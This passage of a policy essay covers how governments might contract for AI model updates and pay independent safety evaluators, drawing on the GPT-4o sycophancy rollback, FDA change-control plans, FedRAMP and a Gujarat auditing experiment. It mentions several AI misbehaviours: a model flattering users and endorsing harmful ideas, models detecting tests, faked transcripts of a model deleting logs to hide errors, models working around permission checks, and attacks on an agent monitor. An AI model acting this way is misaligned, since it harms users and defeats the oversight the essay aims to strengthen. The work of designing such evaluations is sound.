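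Some changes, such as adding servers to cope with demand, need no new test. The agency should take responsibility for its own changes. If it connects a chatbot to personnel files that the developer never knew about, it can't fairly withhold payment when the chatbot reveals them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a routine change can get past a developer's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to the model in about a year. The April update combined several changes, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they probably weakened the part of the training that had kept the model from flattering people.

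The standard tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response over these doubts. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

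VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users soon found ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

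OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to act, and that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

If a government had tied a payment to OpenAI's pre-release tests, it would have had to pay, because the update passed them. A government running its own tests would have caught the fault only if it had tested for sycophancy, which OpenAI had not done. Waiting would have worked better, since an agency that adopted each update a week after the public did would have avoided this one, although that protection depends on other people using the model first.

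OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A contract that let the developer decide which changes were too small to test would repeat that mistake.

### Why an agency can't retest everything

If a developer updated its model every month and a full evaluation took four weeks, testing every update would take 48 weeks a year. The agency would always be about a month behind, accepting each version around the time the developer released the next. At $600,000 per evaluation (an invented figure), it would spend $7.2 million a year on testing.

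Some updates also fix security flaws. If four of the twelve did, the agency would spend 16 weeks of the year using a model with a known flaw while it tested the fixes. Attackers might learn of the flaw from the developer's announcement of the fix.

Repeated testing also makes a good model more likely to fail at least once. Under the strict rule described earlier, which allowed no failures in 2,995 trials, a good model had a 26 per cent chance of failing. Over twelve such tests, it would have a 97 per cent chance of failing at least once. Even under the more lenient rule, where a good model has a 3 per cent chance of failing each test, that chance would be about 31 per cent.

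### Approving changes in advance, as in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by getting a predetermined change control plan approved along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

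- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including the results that each must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA wants a plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain a device on more scans of the same type. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer has to keep its test data separate from its training data, and compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. Comparing it with only the most recent version could miss a device that gets slightly worse at every update.

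If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can go to court to seize the device or stop its sale. This penalty is much stronger than a withheld payment, and it covers sales to every customer.

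A plan can work well for a narrow product. The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, used one to update it. The new version had to meet the original accuracy targets and do no worse than the old one among subgroups of patients, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found approved predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Only 72 per cent of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for. They could not say what was deterring manufacturers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share in its own 2024 sample, but still only 28 of 168 devices,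 or about 17 per cent.

As Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS*, the guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, also doesn't specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version, or how bad they must be. Those decisions are left to the manufacturer. The FDA's accident database can't reveal a gradual decline in performance, because a decline is not an event that anyone has to report.

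A model's performance can decline even if nobody changes the model. A device that was trained on one hospital's patients may do worse when a second hospital starts using it. Afdideh and colleagues built a monitoring system that compares incoming patient data with the original data. With batches of 500 or more patients, it detected the switch to a second hospital every time, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the first.

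Their system also decides separately whether to release a new version and whether the current one is still safe. In one trial with badly corrupted data, it rejected the new version and warned that the old one was failing too. An agency buying AI would need to make both decisions, since refusing an update doesn't make the version already in use safe.

Advance approval suits a frontier model less well than a medical device, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan is "not blanket permission" to replace a model without restriction. Replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 would therefore probably need a new application. An agency could still write such a plan for one use of a model, such as answering questions about benefits.

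The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the supplier described it in advance, but the law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

### Giving notice instead of asking permission

By contrast, FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services sold to US agencies, no longer requires suppliers to get permission for significant changes. *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that they could give notice instead. The permission rule had been one of the main reasons companies ran a separate version of their service for the government, and it delayed agencies' access to new features.

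The new rules become compulsory in 2027, with a grace period for existing services. As FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out, the notice depends on the type of change:

| Type of change | Example | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
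| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, a supplier may make even a transformative change first and send the notices later, which is a sensible way to handle security fixes. Suppliers must also record how they classified each change, and FedRAMP can require a company under a corrective plan to get approval before making changes.

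For AI safety, the main weakness is the definition of a significant change. FedRAMP's older guidance, *Significant Changes*, defines it as one likely to affect a system's security or privacy. A new model that flatters users, or knows more about making weapons, might not qualify, because it could store data just as securely as the old one. The supplier also classifies its own changes. The agency carries the remaining risk, since FedRAMP, in *Significant Change Notifications*, expects the officials who authorise a service to allow for changes by its supplier.

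Notice after the fact can also come too late. If these rules had applied to the GPT-4o update and OpenAI had classed it as adaptive, the notice would have been due by 9 May 2025, about ten days after OpenAI withdrew the update. If OpenAI had classed the update as a routine improvement, it would not have had to send a notice.

### Keeping a fixed version

An agency can avoid most surprises by using a fixed version of a model. Developers already offer business customers dated versions of many models, which stay the same until the developer retires them. An agency can go further and install a copy that the developer cannot access, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

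A contract for a fixed version should cover the filters and instructions around the model as well as the model itself, because the same model may behave differently if the developer changes them. The contract also needs a retirement date, with enough notice for the agency to test a replacement.

A fixed version gets riskier with age because people discover new jailbreaks and the old model isn't updated to resist them. The developer also has to keep computers and staff available for a product that most of its customers have stopped using. This recreates the separate government version that FedRAMP wanted to discourage, although the cost should be modest if many businesses use the same dated version.

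### A contract for re-acceptance

An agency could combine these approaches by paying a monthly fee only for versions it has accepted. If an update fails its test, the developer keeps supplying the previous version and earning the fee, so it has no reason to hurry an update through the test. If the developer switches the agency to an untested version, it earns nothing until it switches back or the new version passes.

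The fee pays for a service the agency has already received, so the rule against milestone payments based on the passage of time would not apply.

Small changes would get a test lasting about three working days. Testing software would run a few thousand requests from the agency's own work, some new each time, and compare the results with those from the version the agency first accepted. The agency or an independent assessor would decide which changes were small, using the kind of information that FedRAMP requires in its notices.

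A full test would follow any of these triggers:

- The developer retrains or replaces the model.
- It loosens a safeguard.
- The model gains a new way to act, such as sending email.
- The agency wants to use it for a new kind of work or data.
- Five small changes have accumulated since the last full test.

The last trigger guards against changes that look harmless one at a time, as those in the GPT-4o update did. The developer could install an emergency security fix immediately, but the fix would have to pass the short test within a few days.

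The developer would also repay part of the fee if a serious fault appeared after acceptance. The contract has to include this term from the start, with examples of serious faults and a limit on the total repayment.

To see how this might work, suppose the fee is $2 million a month. A short test costs $40,000 and a full one $600,000. The agency pays for the first test of each update, and the developer pays for any retest after a failure. For a serious fault, the developer repays half the fee for the months affected. The agency has already accepted one version before January, and the developer makes one update a month:

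| Month | What happens | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| January | A small change passes the short test | Full fee |
| February | The developer installs an emergency fix, which then passes | Full fee |
| March | A small change passes | Full fee |
| April | A new model fails the full test, so the agency keeps the old one | Full fee |
| May | The repaired model passes, as does a small change to the old one | Full fee, less $600,000 for the retest |
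| June | The developer installs a small change and runs it untested for six days | Loses $400,000 |
| July | A tool for sending email passes the full test | Full fee |
| August and September | Two small changes pass | Full fee at the time |
| October | The agency learns that the email tool has been sending private records to the wrong people for two months, and a small change repairs it | Repays $2 million |
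| November | Another new model passes the full test | Full fee |
| December | A small change passes | Full fee |

The developer receives $21.6 million of a possible $24 million and spends $600,000 on the retest. The agency spends $2.16 million on nine short tests and three full ones, less than a third of the cost of fully testing all twelve updates. Including the retest, testing takes about 21 weeks instead of 48.

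The developer loses most from the fault that the tests missed, so it has a reason to look for dangers outside the test, which a simple payment for passing would not give it. But the developer also has a reason, once again, to hide any faults it finds. If the chance of discovery is still one in five, hiding the email fault would cost the developer $400,000 on average, so the contract should charge less than that, perhaps $300,000, for a fault that the developer reports first.

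The contract would probably not delay a public release. Failing the April test cost the developer $600,000, so raising its chance of passing by 15 percentage points would have been worth only $90,000. If the same work also cut the chance of a $2 million repayment by 15 points, that would add another $300,000. A large developer could lose many millions by delaying a new model for a month. The contract mainly protects the agency and the people it serves, by controlling which version the agency uses.

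Bidders would also raise their prices to cover possible repayments. A careful developer should be able to raise its price by less than a careless one, if it can judge its own risk.

### What is easier with software

A developer can retest a repaired AI model in weeks, instead of the years needed for a spacecraft. A short automated test could run overnight if nobody had to check the answers by hand.

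A developer can also release an update to a few users first. Suppose people hold a million conversations with a model each day and an update makes one in 10,000 go seriously wrong. A full release would cause about 100 failures a day. If only 1 per cent of conversations used the update, it would cause about one a day, and the developer would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one within three days.

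The government would still have to recognise the failure. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

Starliner's upcoming cargo flight is a slower, more expensive version of a staged release. NASA has spent an extra $17 million to move up SpaceX flights meant to replace Starliner's, according to NASA OIG.

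A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw a bad version within hours or days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. To get the same protection, an agency should require the developer to keep the last accepted version ready and to practise switching back to it. An agency that runs its own copy has to be able to keep that version and switch back to it itself.

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and train it to ignore its safeguards. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot delete the copies people already have. An agency funding a model whose weights will be published should hold back much of the payment until the model has passed a full test and then spent several months as a hosted service. It should pay that money only if the developer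 has kept the weights private until then.

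## Buying safety evaluations instead of models

When a government hires an evaluator instead of buying a model, a "failed test" can mean that the evaluator did poor work or that the model performed badly. Only poor work is a good reason to withhold the evaluator's fee.

An agency that paid the evaluator only when the model passed would be buying passes. Take an evaluator with a $2 million fee. Careful testing costs it $1.4 million and finds a disqualifying fault 60 per cent of the time. Careless testing costs half as much and finds one 20 per cent of the time. On average, the evaluator would make:

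| | Careful testing | Careless testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fee only if the model passes | Loss of $600,000 | Profit of $900,000 |
| Fee whatever the result | Profit of $600,000 | Profit of $1.3 million |

If the fee doesn't depend on the result, the evaluator gains nothing by passing the model, but it still earns an extra $700,000 by being careless. Paying only for faults would tempt it to exaggerate small ones. The agency therefore needs a way to check the evaluator's work, and economists have tried one on pollution auditors in India.

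### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for industrial plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports.

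The safeguards did not work well. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying only 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to test a different system. It covered 473 plants, and for about half of them the researchers changed four things:

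- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

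Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit when 59 per cent were, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the new terms, not just from choosing more honest firms.

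The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Without the repeat visits, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. An honest auditor could not do the work if the fee didn't cover its cost.

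### How much of this applies to AI

The lesson about auditors probably carries over best, because an AI evaluator can save money by skipping work just as a pollution auditor can. AI tests are easier to repeat in one way, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model, while pollution changes from day to day. But pollution auditors used standard instruments to measure agreed chemicals, whereas two AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an answer was dangerous.

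The operators of the Gujarat plants also knew when their auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. The unannounced repeat visits gave them less chance to prepare. Unannounced tests would not help with an AI model that can detect when it is being tested.

It is less certain that AI developers would react as the plants did. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. It kept its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, and those plants cleaned up most. The better information went to a regulator with strong powers to act on it. US agencies have no comparable power over the release of a frontier model.

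Random assignment also requires several auditors to choose from. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, many more than the number of organisations that can now examine a frontier model in depth.

### Who tests frontier models now

Governments do some of the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, test models with public money, and developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators, and that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model. The European Commission can test models itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety.

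Public money keeps developers from influencing an evaluator through its fee, but a government can also apply pressure. The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the institute's independence. An institute that answers to officials who want a model quickly could face the same pressure that NASA's Starliner managers faced.

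The private arrangements are newer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users, so outsiders will examine the evidence and publish their reasoning. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

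This right to redact can greatly limit what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

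According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work but used Anthropic's models free of charge. METR relies on donations instead. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, and it says on its fundraising page that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers.

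In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

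Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. The pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short of the pledge, but welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary.

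Since METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers, the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system does not arise in the same form. But they need access, which only the developers can give. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined four developers and let each of them withdraw without public notice. The report acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

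The newest commitments come closest to Gujarat's old system. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date, each will form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have a reason to be lenient to keep the job.

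### A contract that pays for careful work

A government contract could borrow the main features of the Gujarat experiment. The recent assessments give a rough idea of how large such a contract would be. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. Apollo's team of six for four months comes to two person-years if they all work full time. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, including overheads, the staff would cost about $260,000 for METR's work and $1 million for Apollo's.

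The example below uses a team of Apollo's size and adds $400,000 for computing and outside experts, so careful work costs $1.4 million. The agency pays $2 million, in five parts. A careless evaluator assigns two people instead of six, which saves it $667,000. It runs all the agreed tests but uses poor tools and reads few of the results.

| What the agency pays for | Payment available | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
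|---|---|---|---|
| Access obtained, or a refusal documented | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Agreed tests completed | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Report delivered, whatever its result | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Results that a second team can repeat | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Ten planted faults, at $60,000 for each one found | $600,000 | $480,000 (finds eight) | $120,000 (finds two) |
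| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | **$1,880,000** | **$1,120,000** |
| Cost of the work | | $1,400,000 | $733,000 |
| Profit | | $480,000 | $387,000 |

The careless evaluator loses $760,000 in payments, slightly more than it saved. The agency has to tie half the price to the checks to make carelessness even this unprofitable. If it halved the two check payments and added the difference to the fee for the report, a careless evaluator would lose only $380,000 and come out $287,000 ahead of a careful one.

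The agency can widen the margin without spending more. If an evaluator's results don't hold up, the agency could use the usual rules for faulty work to make the evaluator repeat the tests at its own expense, which would use up most of what the evaluator saved. The agency could also leave that evaluator out of the next round of contracts.

The agency makes the first three payments for work it can verify from records. For the tests, the evaluator hands over the logs, including the number of trials and failures in every attempt. The report must cover every agreed topic and list the questions the evaluator could not answer, but the agency pays the same amount whether the model looks safe or dangerous.

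The second team reruns a random fifth of the tests, the same share as in Gujarat. Because an AI model's test results vary from run to run, the contract should state how far the two teams' results may differ. If the first team found three failures in 1,000 trials and the second found six, the difference could easily be chance, but if the second found 20, the first team probably missed something. The agency would pay the second team a flat fee, perhaps $300,000, so that it gains nothing by contradicting the first.

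### Planting faults

Repeating an evaluator's tests shows whether it ran them properly, but two teams could use the same weak test and agree that nothing was wrong. Planting faults measures what an evaluator can find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist Rahman for a similar contract, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the worker reports it. Duflo and colleagues did not need to make secret changes in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own.

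The simplest method is to plant false records. If the evaluator has to review 50,000 transcripts of a model at work, the second team could insert a few fake ones in which the model deletes a log to hide a mistake. The team could also switch off one filter on the copy under test, so the model answers a type of request it should refuse. The most realistic method, and the most expensive, is to train a copy of the model to misbehave in some hidden way. The last two methods usually require help from the developer, whose staff might warn the evaluator, so the agency should not rely on those methods alone.

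Ten planted faults are enough to tell a good evaluator from a poor one fairly reliably. If a careful team has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each fault, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding fewer than six. With three planted faults, it would have a 10 per cent chance of finding fewer than two.

The evaluator should submit its findings before the second team reveals which faults it planted, then remove those faults from the final report so that nobody blames the developer for them. An evaluator could also collect every bonus by reporting everything as a fault, so the agency could deduct $20,000 for each reported fault that neither the records nor a repeat test supports.

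A good score shows that the evaluator can find faults like the ones the second team planted. It is weaker evidence that the evaluator can find faults nobody imagined, so people outside both teams should plant some of the faults.

### When the developer controls access

An evaluator can do little if the developer refuses it access. Paying only for access would make this worse, because a developer could cost an evaluator it disliked $200,000 by refusing. The contract above therefore pays the same amount for a documented refusal. The agency can treat a refusal as a finding and decline to buy the model.

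A more reliable approach is to require access for an evaluator in the contract for the model. The developer would agree to give an evaluator chosen by the agency the kinds of access the contract lists, and to let the agency read the unredacted report. The public version would leave out secrets. A developer might well refuse these terms for the sums that governments now spend on frontier AI. It could more easily accept a short list of security checks on the evaluator's staff than an open-ended right to examine its research.

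### The shortage of evaluators

METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so assigning evaluators at random would often select the same evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

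METR's record is evidence against the charge that it tells developers what they want to hear. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise its report. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even an honest evaluator can have too few staff, though, and an agency can't assume that every new evaluator will be as willing to criticise a company it depends on.

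Steady government contracts could help more evaluators get started. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which suggests that the field can grow. New firms would need to learn the work, though. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An agency could use planted faults to judge a newcomer without relying on its reputation.

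The six companies in the White House agreement could pay for this themselves. If each put $2.3 million into a common fund, the $13.8 million would buy one evaluation of each company on the terms above, including the second team. Someone other than the companies would choose the auditors. This would copy the central pool in Gujarat, and the government would not need to buy a model.

### Testing less on a fixed price

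Under a fixed price, the evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The checks above reduce the temptation to skimp on agreed tests, but they do less to encourage the evaluator to follow up on unexpected results. An evaluator that notices something odd in the last week would have to investigate at its own expense, so it might prefer to ignore it.

The agency could keep a separate budget for such cases, as NASA did for its special studies. A $300,000 reserve could pay for about another month of a full team's work when the evaluator showed early evidence of a new problem. For open-ended searches, the agency could use the level-of-effort contract described earlier. Even a short search can find problems. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and had discovered several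 new weaknesses.

### Making the result count

A developer can release a model even after an evaluation finds serious safety problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Publishing the report puts some pressure on the developer because customers and reporters can read it, but redactions weaken that pressure.

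An agency can at least bind itself by stating, before the tests begin, which findings would stop it from using the model, such as evidence that the model works around permission checks in more than 1 in 1,000 sessions. Managers who wanted the product would then find it harder to explain away a bad result. If the findings ruled out the model, the developer would lose the sale but the evaluator would still keep its fee.

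Even that decision may come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company while its developer is still using it for research. An evaluator would have to be present during training, and someone would need the authority to stop the work if the evaluator found a serious fault. The White House commitments give the auditors no such authority. A company could hire its auditor by 31 December and release several models before the auditor had reported on any.
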